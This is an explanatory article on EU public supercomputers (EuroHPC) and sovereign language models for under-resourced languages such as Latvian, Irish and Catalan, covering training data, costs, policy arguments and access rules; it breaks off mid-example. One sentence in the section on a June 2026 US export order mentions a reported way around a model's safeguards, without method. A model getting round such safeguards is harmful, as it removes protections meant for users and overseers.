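# Publicly Funded Supercomputers and Sovereign Language Models for Under-Resourced Languages

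## Under-resourced languages, language models and public supercomputers

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns from very large amounts of text, typically more than half of it in English. Since about 2022, governments in Europe and elsewhere have supported models that work in other languages, mostly by giving research groups and companies free time on public supercomputers. Many of the people behind these projects want a sovereign model, meaning one that a state or region can inspect, run and change without a foreign supplier's permission. Programmes differ on how much of this they require.

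### Official, minority and under-resourced languages

An under-resourced language has little digital text, few software tools and few tests compared with English, whatever its legal status. The EU has 24 official languages, and Article 41 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles anyone to write to the EU's institutions in one of them and get an answer in the same language. A minority language is one whose speakers are outnumbered within their state. Latvian, Irish and Catalan combine these properties differently.

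*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of Latvian speakers at 1.84 million, nearly everyone in Latvia. People there use the language for news, shopping, school and government, and much of that writing ends up online. *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* (Oepen, Bañón and colleagues, 2025) reports about 12 billion tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes) of Latvian in the largest public web collection it examined. German had 31 times as many.

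Irish is an official language of Ireland and of the EU, and about 1.2 million people in Ireland, roughly a fifth of the population, can use it. Nearly all of them also speak English and do most of their reading and writing in it. The same web collections hold at most 0.8 billion tokens of Irish. Estonian has fewer speakers, about 0.9 million, but nearly 18 times as much text. Official status does not guarantee much use, even inside the EU's institutions. A collection of European Parliament speeches in *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) contains 14,086 in English, 243 in Maltese and 80 in Irish.

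Catalan is not an official EU language, so Article 41 does not cover it. It shares official status with Spanish in Catalonia and some other parts of Spain, but its speakers are a minority of the national population. Catalan is commonly estimated to have around nine million speakers. The web holds about 18 billion tokens of Catalan, more than for six of the 24 official EU languages and over 20 times as many as for Irish.

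How under-resourced a language appears also depends on which languages it is compared with. *EuroAlpaca* (2026), a set of training examples in 50 European languages and regional varieties, places Catalan in its high-resource tier and Irish and Maltese in the middle one, because languages such as Faroese, Friulian and Asturian occupy the bottom. Oepen and colleagues compared 36 languages, including all 24 official EU languages, and Irish and Maltese ranked last. Because the three public web collections they used (FineWeb, HPLT 2.0 and MADLAD-400) overlap heavily, they took the largest of the three counts for each language instead of adding them up.

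| Tokens of web text | Official EU languages |
|---|---|
| Over 1 trillion | English |
| 100 billion to 1 trillion | Dutch, French, German, Greek, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish |
| 10 to 100 billion | Bulgarian, Croatian, Czech, Danish, Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Romanian, Slovak, Slovenian, Swedish |
| 1 to 10 billion | None (Basque and Galician, co-official in Spain, fall here) |
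| Under 1 billion | Irish, Maltese |

By these counts, English has about 21,000 times as much text as Irish. This is probably too high, because the makers of FineWeb favoured volume for English and removed duplicate pages only within each crawl. In HPLT 2.0 the ratio is closer to 6,000. The order of magnitude is fairly certain, though. Hakimov and colleagues, writing in August 2026, also found that the amount of crawled text varies by four orders of magnitude across the 30 languages they studied.

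### Making a language model

Building a language model starts with collecting text. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes how a European research consortium built one of the largest open text collections. The consortium began with 7.2 petabytes of web pages archived by two non-profit organisations, the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. Software extracted the readable text from each page, guessed its language, removed duplicates and near-duplicates, and scored the remaining text for quality. The resulting collection contains about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages, and 55% of the tokens are English.

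A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens. Developers usually build one by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Because frequent pairs merge first, common English words tend to become single tokens, while words in a small language break into fragments. Hakimov and colleagues measured about 1.4 tokens per word for English and 3.0 for Maltese. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so a Maltese speaker pays about twice as much for the same content.

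The tokeniser also distorts counts like those in the table. Latvian and Catalan each have a little over 12 billion tokens in the FineWeb2 collection, but *FineWeb2* (2025) reports 5.4 billion words for Latvian and 8.3 billion for Catalan. A ranking by tokens therefore makes Latvian look better supplied than it is.

Pre-training is the long and expensive stage. A model consists of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns the tokens it has seen into a probability for every possible next token. They start out random. During pre-training the computer runs through the text, compares each prediction with the token that really came next, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the right token becomes more probable. The quantity it tries to reduce is the loss:

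loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss would be zero if p were always 1, and about 1.39 if p were always one quarter.

EuroLLM-22B has 22.6 billion parameters, and its developers pre-trained it on about 4 trillion tokens, keeping the highest-quality text for the later phases. All the Irish text in the largest of the three web collections would make up one five-thousandth of such a run. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly in many languages but may respond to a question by generating more questions.

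Instruction tuning trains the base model further so that it can answer requests. Developers use a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses, and score the model only on the response. The EuroLLM team used about 10.6 million such examples. They had several existing open models write answers to publicly available requests, and a separate model chose the best of them. English made up 60% of the examples, mathematics, science and programming another 20%, and the 34 other languages the remaining 20%.

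Small languages are also at a disadvantage in testing, the last stage of development. Developers measure general knowledge, school mathematics, translation and the ability to follow instructions, but most multilingual tests are translations of English ones. A low score in Latvian may be due as much to a clumsy translation as to a weak model. Human translations of one widely used mathematics test exist in only ten languages. Hakimov and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using a list of forbidden ones. A program checks whether the players kept the rules and reached the goal, so nobody has to write reference answers in each language. The instructions still need translating, and native speakers checked the translations for only six of the 30 languages.

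### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Developers also decide how much to release. The owner of a closed model keeps its parameters private, and other people use it through a website or a paid connection. Anyone can download, run and further train the parameters of an open-weight model, most of which are called weights. Developers of a fully open model also publish the training data, the code and records of the training. The EuroLLM team released its base and tuned models together with its multilingual web text, instruction examples and code.

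The difference between open weights and open training data matters for sovereignty. With open weights, a ministry can run a model on its own machines and adapt it to its own documents, but it also needs the data to find out which Latvian newspapers went into the model or to repeat the training with more of them. Some users of open-weight models also still depend on outside suppliers. In their August 2026 test, Hakimov and colleagues ran three smaller open-weight models on their own hardware but reached four larger ones through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests to companies hosting the models.

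### Supercomputers and EuroHPC

A supercomputer consists of many computers, called nodes, linked by a network fast enough for them to work together on a single problem. Recent supercomputers get most of their computing power from graphics processors, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images, which involves doing the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once.

Scientists bought these supercomputers mainly for simulation. In a climate model, each processor calculates the weather in its own patch of the atmosphere, then exchanges results with its neighbours before the next time step. Training a language model works in much the same way. Each GPU processes its own share of the text, or holds its own part of the model, and the GPUs combine their results before each parameter update. Both jobs need a fast network and fast arithmetic on large grids of numbers. Training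 also needs less numerical precision than most simulations, so the same chip can do more calculations per second.

Computing time is usually measured in GPU hours, each equal to one GPU in use for one hour. Some centres count node hours instead, and a node often contains four GPUs. *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) describes 38 small models, each trained on a single language. They were trained by OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European organisations with EU funding, and the HPLT project. Each model has 2.15 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, which took about 3,000 GPU hours, the equivalent of 100 GPUs running for 30 hours. Training on 100 billion tokens would mean repeating all the Latvian text in HPLT 2.0 about ten times, and all the Irish text about 155 times.

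These models ran on LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, in the network of the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). The EU and the participating states set up EuroHPC in 2018 to buy supercomputers together and share them, and researchers and companies apply to it for computing time. According to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*, it has procured twelve machines. The largest is JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, which ranked fifth in the world in June 2026. It is Europe's first exascale computer, meaning it can carry out a billion billion calculations per second. EuroHPC lists training language models among JUPITER's uses, along with simulating the Earth's climate and designing new materials.

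### From BLOOM to December 2026

- **2022, France.** BigScience, an open collaboration of about a thousand researchers that the company Hugging Face coordinated, trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages. Catalan and Basque were among them, but German, Latvian and Irish were not.
- **2022–2023, Sweden.** AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, and its partners trained GPT-SW3 for Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and English. They used Berzelius, a machine at Linköping University that a private foundation had donated, so the public share of this early project was smaller than in France.
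- **2023, Finland.** A team led from the University of Turku used LUMI to train FinGPT, a family of Finnish models and one of the first from a EuroHPC machine. It also took BLOOM and continued its pre-training with Finnish text added.
- **2024–2025.** The EuroLLM team released its first models for all 24 official languages, with 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. They had trained them on MareNostrum 5, the EuroHPC machine in Barcelona. OpenEuroLLM's 38 single-language models followed in July 2025.
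- **2026.** EuroLLM-22B appeared. So did a technical paper on *TildeOpen 30b*, a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde built with an award from a EuroHPC competition. It covers Latvian, Irish and Maltese. In March OpenEuroLLM (2026) reported a large set of synthetic training text, meaning text that models write or translate, because web crawls could not supply enough for most European languages. The consortium's timetable, OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables*, put the first release of its own models at 31 July.
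- **December 2026.** Public projects now have models that cover every official EU language, and the strongest results still come from American companies. In the August test by Hakimov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 beat all seven open-weight models in each of the 24 languages. For lack of money and time, the researchers left out EuroLLM and the other EU-funded models.

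## Why governments pay for language models

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) opens with three aims for AI policy: a more competitive economy, the defence of democratic values and the protection of cultural diversity. It later adds strategic autonomy, meaning that Europe should not have to depend on others in science and critical industries. Governments that pay for language models usually give some mixture of these reasons. The reasons rest on four arguments, which concern small markets, foreign suppliers, language and culture, and industry. These arguments do not all support the same kind of model or the same languages.

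### Small markets

A company that wants its model to work well in a language has to find text, pay native speakers to write tests and check answers, and repeat some of this for every new model. These costs do not depend on how many people speak the language, but revenue does, so small languages tend to get good service late or never.

An invented example gives an idea of the effect. Suppose this work costs €2 million a year for each language, and each subscriber brings in €50 a year after the cost of running the model. Then:

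yearly result = speakers × share won × €50 − €2 million

The share won is the proportion of speakers who subscribe only because the model is good in their language. It excludes people who would have subscribed anyway and used the model in English or Spanish. The table uses an assumed share of 1% for German and Latvian and 0.1% for Catalan and Irish. The share is lower for Catalan and Irish because nearly all their speakers also know a language the model already handles well.

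| Language | Speakers | Subscribers won | Extra revenue | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90 million | 900,000 | €45 million | +€43 million |
| Catalan | 9 million | 9,000 | €450,000 | −€1.55 million |
| Latvian | 1.84 million | 18,400 | €920,000 | −€1.08 million |
| Irish | 1.2 million | 1,200 | €60,000 | −€1.94 million |

All the figures except the speaker numbers are hypothetical, and 1% is probably too high for Latvian, since many Latvians know English or Russian. Catalan has nearly five times as many speakers as Latvian but would bring in about half as much revenue. A company would need a language with 4 million speakers to break even if it won 1% of them as customers, or 40 million if it won 0.1%.

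Economists call an unprofitable product a market failure only when it is worth more to society than it costs and suppliers cannot charge for enough of the benefit to cover that cost. If a good Latvian model were worth only €920,000 a year to everyone in Latvia, spending €2 million on it would be a waste. The case for public money rests on benefits that suppliers cannot charge for through subscriptions. Other developers can reuse an open collection of Latvian text at no extra cost, for example, and people may keep using a language partly because their software works in it.

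Sceptics reply that the fixed cost has fallen. A large general model applies much of what it learns in English to other languages, so a company can now add a language with relatively little text. Commercial models therefore handle many small languages well, and they came first in the test by Hakimov and colleagues. If the yearly cost in the example falls to €200,000, a company makes a profit of €720,000 on Latvian and €250,000 on Catalan but still loses €140,000 on Irish.

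The argument is now much weaker for Latvian than it was a few years ago, and it is strongest for languages whose speakers are few and bilingual. Even for those languages, it may be easier to justify paying for text and tests, which commercial developers could also use, than for a whole model. Public projects are not obviously cheaper per language either. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* page lists €20.65 million in EU funding for that consortium, or about €860,000 per official EU language.

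### Foreign suppliers

The argument from dependence applies even when foreign models serve users well. Its premises are that Europeans will use AI for important work, that foreign companies own the best models, and that those companies can raise prices or stop supplying them, by choice or because their governments order them to. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) says that foreign dependencies in AI "can be weaponised". At the time, officials had no example of a government cutting off a leading language model.

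On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and disagreed that this justified a recall. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

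European policy writers took up the episode at once. Baker (2026), in *Europe and Open Source AI*, a paper by a co-founder of the Mozilla software project, acknowledges that the US government lifted the controls within weeks, but argues that people outside Europe can grant and withdraw access to the strongest models. OpenAI also held back a release that month at the White House's request, and Reuters reported that China was considering limits of its own. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* describes an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that the Commission adopted on 7 July, with nine measures, some of them on access to the strongest systems. Access could also come late without a government order. The title of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) describes one such delay.

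The June order proves that access can be cut off suddenly, but it is weaker evidence for a publicly funded Latvian model. It applied to all foreigners and in practice to Americans too, so Washington was not singling out Europe. It also covered only two of Anthropic's models, so an office using an older Claude model to draft letters in Latvian would have been unaffected. Offices that needed Fable 5 would have lost it, and no European public model could have replaced it. A commentary from VUB, the Dutch-speaking university in Brussels, published within days of the order, called a competitive European model at the top level "simply impossible", mainly because the best models help their developers improve them further.

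A local model therefore protects against a different event, the loss of all acceptable foreign services at once. A government could guard against that by keeping a copy of an American or Chinese open-weight model. *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, an essay written after the order, puts the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 five or six months behind the strongest public models, and calls it a "tempting framing" to conclude from this small gap that Europe should build its own. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, objects that uncritical use of Chinese models replaces one dependency with another. That is true of future versions, which the developer may not publish, but less true of a copy the government already has.

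The good performance of commercial models in small languages does not weaken this argument. A model's score in Latvian does not affect whether a foreign government can switch it off, and Latvian offices will rely on the service more as it improves.

### Four meanings of digital sovereignty

Politicians often contrast "digital sovereignty" with dependence, but the phrase has at least four meanings: ownership of the technology, legal control over it, the ability to switch to another supplier, and the ability to build a replacement.

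Nine days before the American order, the European Commission published a package of laws and plans that included *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). According to the consultancy DeHavilland, the package treats sovereignty as control over essential technologies, services and data while still trading with the rest of the world. This control is mostly legal, with some ability to switch. The package's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would make sovereignty a graded standard for cloud services. Providers would have to pass an audit by national authorities, and level 4 would require full control over the software supply chain without interference from outside the EU, according to Digital Watch's *The EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power*.

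Owning a model means holding the rights to it, and those rights can change hands. The Finnish company Silo, a partner in OpenEuroLLM, has belonged to the American chipmaker AMD since 2024. Baker recommends safeguards that keep publicly funded AI open to the public after a takeover. Legal control depends on whose courts and ministries can give orders to the people running the model. If a Latvian agency runs a model on its own machine, Latvian and EU law apply, wherever the model was trained. The ability to switch depends on having a good enough alternative ready and software that works with more than one supplier. The ability to build depends on people, text and computing time.

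| Meaning | Foreign open-weight model on a local machine | Locally trained, fully open model |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No, but the licence may allow almost any use | Yes, while the developer stays in local hands |
| Legal control | Over its use, but not over its training | Over both |
| Ability to switch | Yes | Yes, if the model is good enough |
| Ability to build | No, apart from skills in adapting models | Yes, for models of similar size |

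A foreign open-weight model already meets much of a ministry's daily need, and local training mainly adds the ability to build models. Both options rely on processors that come mainly from American companies, so neither gives complete independence.

### Should Europe build frontier models?

Some researchers want Europe to be able to build its own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Christian Cyron of the Helmholtz Centre Hereon and Jenia Jitsev of the Jülich research centre make this case in the Helmholtz Association's *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*. They consider using American and Chinese open-weight models legitimate but not sufficient.

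Cyron and Jitsev's first reason is access, since developers decide with each release whether to publish the weights, and politicians can stop them from doing so. They add that nobody has shown that an older open model can be adapted to match the next generation. A country with only old weights would therefore fall behind in everything that depends on the new ones. They also think that authorities cannot assess a model's risks from its weights, because its behaviour depends largely on its training data and methods. They expect frontier models to be deeply embedded in public administration by the 2030s, and say that only people who have built such models can examine them properly. Finally, developers learn what a new generation of models can do before anyone else, and can keep the models to themselves for as long as they like.

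The point about older models also counts against a European project that finishes a generation late, because if nobody can adapt last year's Chinese model to match this year's best, the same is probably true of last year's European one. The argument about risk holds up better, because a team learns how training shapes behaviour even if its model is not the best. But that argument does not show that every country or language needs its own model. Cyron and Jitsev say that specialised models for narrow tasks are not enough for sovereignty.

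Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, start from the same concern but reach a different conclusion. Monika Schnitzer chairs Germany's council of economic experts, and the group also includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager. They regard guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial, and say Europe could either secure access to foreign models or develop its own. They concentrate on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

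*Evropa a špičková AI*, a Czech summary of the strategy by Nič (2026), reports that the group estimates the cost at about €800 billion for the first three years and considers a half-hearted attempt probably the worst option. For comparison, in December 2026 several European countries agreed on a joint frontier laboratory with a little over €1 billion to start with, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. EU funding for OpenEuroLLM is about one forty-thousandth of the group's estimate.

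Their alternative is a trade with American and Chinese companies, which urgently need places to build data centres. European countries would offer land, quick permits and electricity, and in return the companies would guarantee access to their models on the same terms as customers at home. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI data centre capacity, and Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports a target of 15% by 2030. Because the world total is also growing, Europe would have to more than triple its capacity to reach that target. If the world total doubled, Europe would need six times its current capacity.

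A contract with a company does not stop the company's government from issuing another order like the one in June. Nič explains that the group relies on the location of the data centre, because a company that broke the agreement could lose its electricity supply and, in an extreme case, its chips. That risk would give companies a strong reason to lobby against an export ban, but it is much less certain to stop a government that sees a threat to national security. The plan also assumes that AI may transform the economy within a few years, which the group calls contestable. Some of its advice, such as faster permits and more experts in government, would be useful even if that assumption is wrong.

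Neither proposal offers much support for building a medium-sized model for one or a few small languages. Cyron and Jitsev would count it as practice at best, and Schnitzer and colleagues would rather put political effort into access. The case for such a model has to rest on language and culture, or on industry.

### Official languages and culture

Public bodies cannot choose which languages to use by market size. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to a reply in any official language, and its Article 22 requires the EU to respect linguistic diversity. National and regional laws put similar duties on ministries, courts and town halls. If these offices use language models to answer the public, the models have to work in Maltese as well as German.

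The European Parliament applied this principle to technology in a resolution of September 2018, *Language Equality in the Digital Age*. Parliament warned that more than 20 European languages were in danger of digital extinction and called for a large, long-term funding programme. The EU then paid for European Language Equality, a project whose 52 partners defined digital language equality as a state in which every language has the technology and the wider conditions it needs to survive and prosper. They proposed a programme to reach it by 2030. The proposal covers speech recognition, spelling checkers, dictionaries and other tools as well as language models. It also includes languages without official status, which the duty to answer letters does not help.

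Languages play a smaller part in the European Commission's AI plans of 2025. The passages on linguistic diversity in its Apply AI Strategy mostly concern culture and the media, such as platforms that translate news for audiences in other countries. Covering all 24 official EU languages became a more prominent aim in June 2026, when the Commission chose the winner of a competition to build an open frontier model (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

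A government office can meet a legal duty to answer in a particular language however it produces the text. A Latvian office that sends a correct answer in Latvian has done its duty whether a civil servant, a public model or GPT-5.4 wrote the draft. Privacy rules may prevent the office from sending personal files to a foreign service, but it could avoid that problem by running a foreign open-weight model on its own computer. The duty is therefore a reason to fund a model only where the available ones write the language badly, and it then applies even if the language has few speakers.

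The cultural argument is that a model trained mostly on English text may write fluent Latvian and still explain an inheritance according to American law, or assume American school grades. Some evidence exists for a similar bias in values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of five OpenAI models with surveys from many countries. All five models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which suggests the bias is smaller for Swedes than for Bulgarians. Telling the newer models to answer as a person from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's surveys in 71–81% of cases, so users can correct part of the bias without new training.

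Local training does not automatically remove the bias either. AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) describes translating high-quality English text into Swedish, Icelandic, Hungarian and Spanish for pre-training. The translated Icelandic text largely keeps the subjects and assumptions of the English original. The cultural argument is therefore mainly a reason to collect books, newspapers and broadcasts originally produced in the language. A government gains less from training a model at home if most of the text comes from elsewhere.

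### Skills, firms and research

The industrial argument is that people learn to build models by building them, and spread this knowledge when they change jobs or found companies. The European Commission's AI Continent plan presents public computing power as one way to attract academic, technical and industrial talent. The Apply AI Strategy promises free time on EuroHPC machines to the winners of competitions for open frontier models. It also encourages public administrations to buy European open-source products, so that start-ups have customers. *Leapfrogging our way to European sovereignty in AI* (2025), from the German government's innovation agency SPRIND, warns that Europe will become more dependent if it does not train its own models.

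This argument holds even if the resulting model doesn't beat GPT-5.4. Thirty engineers who have trained a mediocre Latvian model can still adapt a better one, judge a supplier's claims, or teach others. Baker makes the related point that users of open models from abroad get the capability, but not the understanding that comes from taking part in the decisions. The argument also applies to all the languages, since a team that trains a model for Estonian learns much the same things as one that works on Portuguese. For that reason, it does not explain why the state should pay for a model in a particular language, or for models in 24 of them.

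Economists have objected to the emphasis on machines. Martens (2024), writing for the think tank Bruegel, argued that Europe's supercomputers did not suit AI, that catching up with the big American companies already cost more than EU budgets could bear, and that Europe lacked the business outlets a successful model needs to earn money. The EU has since ordered machines designed for AI, which answers part of the complaint about hardware. The rest of his argument has held up. According to Nič, European model developers take in less than 2% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and customers spend about a hundred times as much on the leading American models as on a European one that follows closely behind. Martens later became a special adviser to Schnitzer and colleagues.

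The newsletter article *EU launches strategy to foster ‘sovereign’ AI ecosystem* makes a broader criticism of the Apply AI Strategy and its budget of about €1 billion. It describes the strategy as driven by producers who want to sell AI, with no account of the value it would add. The experts whom the Commission consulted were also cautious. In the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026), they point out that private investment drives frontier development worldwide, and their first priority is better market conditions. Only some of them recommended public bets on promising projects, as a second priority.

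The skills argument would be easier to judge if governments counted how many of the people they trained stayed in Europe and how many companies used their work. The argument also depends on projects having enough computing time to finish. In March 2026, a year into the project and after a large EuroHPC award, OpenEuroLLM coordinator Jan Hajič told AI Sweden that securing more computing time for the final models remained a significant challenge.

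## How EuroHPC computing time is funded and allocated

EuroHPC's rules for allocating computing time date from when nearly all applicants were scientists. The Council of the EU has since changed them twice to accommodate AI.

### The law and the budget

The Council of the EU founded EuroHPC with a regulation in 2018. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) replaced that regulation and is still the legal basis. It allows up to €3.08 billion from the EU budget for 2021–2027, provided the participating states together contribute at least as much. Nearly two thirds of the EU money comes from Digital Europe, a programme for building technical capacity, and is spent mainly on the machines. The research programme Horizon Europe adds up to €900 million for software, applications and European chip designs, and another €200 million pays for connections between the sites.

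The 2021 regulation treated AI as one use of supercomputers among many. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised start-ups access to the supercomputers to train their models. EuroHPC had no power to buy computers specifically for that purpose, so the Council amended the regulation. EuroHPC JU (2024) announced on 9 July 2024 that the amendment was in force. According to the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), EuroHPC can now buy "AI-optimised" supercomputers, with the EU paying up to half of the purchase and running costs. Each host must also open a single contact point for start-ups, small companies and scientists.

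The amendment introduced the AI Factory, a EuroHPC supercomputing site with added AI hardware and support staff. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 of them, along with 13 Antennas, which are national offices that connect local users to a factory in another country. Several countries with small languages have an Antenna instead of a machine. Latvia and Iceland are attached to the Finnish factory, Malta to the Greek one, and Ireland to those in Luxembourg and France. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that €2.6 billion has been raised for factories and Antennas. Total investment in supercomputers and AI Factories over 2021–2027 is about €10 billion, including national contributions.

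### Who pays for a machine and who gets its time

Under the regulation, each funder receives a share of a machine's computing time in proportion to what it pays. For the largest machines, the EU pays up to 50% of the purchase and running costs and receives the same percentage of the computing time. For mid-range machines, the limit is 35%. The host country, or a group of countries that share the host's costs, pays the rest and keeps the remaining time.

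JUPITER cost about €500 million to buy and run for six years. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. EuroHPC therefore allocates half of the computing time and German institutions allocate the rest. The machine has about 24,000 GPUs, which would supply some 210 million GPU hours in a year of uninterrupted operation. EuroHPC's half would be 105 million, minus the hours lost to maintenance.

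National shares of computing time matter a good deal to small languages. Eleven countries, including Finland, Estonia, Iceland and Denmark, jointly funded LUMI and agree among themselves how to divide their share of its time. An Estonian research group can therefore apply to both EuroHPC and its own country for time on LUMI. Latvia did not join the group, so Latvian teams have to compete for the EU's share.

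### The machines

Four EuroHPC supercomputers have enough GPUs for large language models. The counts are rounded.

| Machine | Place | GPU type | Number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | AMD MI250X | 11,900 |
| Leonardo | Bologna, Italy | NVIDIA A100 | 13,800 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Barcelona, Spain | NVIDIA H100 | 4,500 |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | NVIDIA GH200 | 24,000 |

The main GPU nodes in all four machines hold four GPUs each, but the amount of work a GPU does in an hour differs between machines. JUPITER's chips are a generation newer than Leonardo's and process considerably more text in an hour. LUMI's chips come from AMD, while most developers of language models write and test their software on NVIDIA's, so a team that moves to LUMI may need weeks to adapt its code.

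LISA, an upgrade that adds newer AI hardware to Leonardo, first entered the world ranking of supercomputers in November, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Europe's second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027 near Paris and will use AMD GPUs. The French manufacturer Bull will supply LUMI-AI, a successor to LUMI for AI work.

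### The access modes

EuroHPC runs several application routes at the same time. Most of their limits appear in EuroHPC JU's March 2026 overview, its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, and its *AI Factories Access Calls*.

| Access mode | Main applicants | Size | Duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies new to supercomputers | Small, on one machine | 1–3 months | 2 working days |
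| Fast Lane | Small companies with experience | Up to 50,000 GPU hours, on one machine | 1–3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | Over 50,000 GPU hours | Up to 1 year | Expert panel, two cut-off dates a month |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Universities, institutes, public bodies, partners in EU projects | Fixed amount | 1 year | 1 month after a cut-off date |
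| Benchmark | Teams testing their software | Fixed amount | 2–3 months | 2 weeks after a monthly cut-off |
| Development | Teams writing or improving code | Fixed amount | 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks after a monthly cut-off |
| Regular | Any field, large projects | Large | 1 year | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | Any field, the largest projects | Very large | 1 year | Up to 6 months |
| Strategic | Projects that EuroHPC's board considers strategic for the EU | No limit in the regulation | No limit in the regulation | The board decides |

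Playground and Fast Lane work on a first-come, first-served basis. For Playground, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), staff check only that the applicant is eligible and that the project can technically run, without comparing it with other proposals. A panel of experts chooses among Large Scale applicants. Companies that have won a challenge award from the EIC Accelerator, an EU funding scheme for start-ups, skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue.

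The AI for Science mode offers researchers something similar. Reviewers assess each proposal unless the team has an EU research grant, in which case the proposal passes without a second evaluation. In June 2025 awards lasted six months, and by March 2026 EuroHPC had extended them to twelve.

Benchmark, Development and Regular access are the older scientific modes, and language-model teams use the first two mainly to test and tune their training software. Extreme Scale covers the largest requests, from any field. It has separate tracks for scientists, industry and public administration, and its hours come from the four machines in the table above (Juuvinmaa, 2026, *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open*). Reviewers rank proposals by excellence, by innovation and impact, and by the quality of the plan.

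Projects can receive computing time through strategic access without an open competition. The regulation lets EuroHPC's Governing Board, which includes the Commission and the participating states, set special rules for these projects. The regulation's examples include Destination Earth, an EU project that builds a digital replica of the planet for studying climate and extreme weather. In November 2026, EuroHPC JU published a board decision on giving Destination Earth computing time. OpenEuroLLM has a strategic access allocation, and the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the Commission's competition for an open frontier model, is also due to receive free computing hours.

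### Who gets time free and who pays

Public bodies and universities can use EuroHPC computing time for free, as can small and medium-sized companies that use it for innovation. Larger companies get free time only for projects that are funded by Horizon Europe or Digital Europe, or that hold an EU quality label for good proposals. Otherwise they pay a market price, and this paid commercial work may take up at most 20% of the EU's time on each machine. The fees help cover EuroHPC's running costs.

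Applicants need not come from the EU. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* lists Norway, Iceland, Ukraine, Türkiye and the United Kingdom among the countries eligible for the older machines. All users must acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, help to publicise the results and submit a final report. Most must also follow the EU's open-science rules and share what they learned. Small companies doing private innovation are exempt, so they can train a model on public machines free of charge and keep it closed. A government that wants publicly funded computing time to produce an open model therefore has to attach that condition itself.

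EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allows up to 30% of the EU's share of computing time for industrial AI and up to 25% for AI in science. EuroHPC can leave part of either allocation unused if too few good proposals arrive. On JUPITER alone, these limits would allow companies about 31 million GPU hours a year and scientific AI projects about 26 million. The largest possible Fast Lane award is roughly 0.05% of the EU's half of JUPITER's yearly computing time.

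### One application, step by step

Suppose a company in Malta with twelve employees sells document search to law firms and wants a model that writes good legal Maltese. It plans to take an open-weight model of about 9 billion parameters and train it further on Maltese text. (The company and its figures are invented, but the rules are real.)

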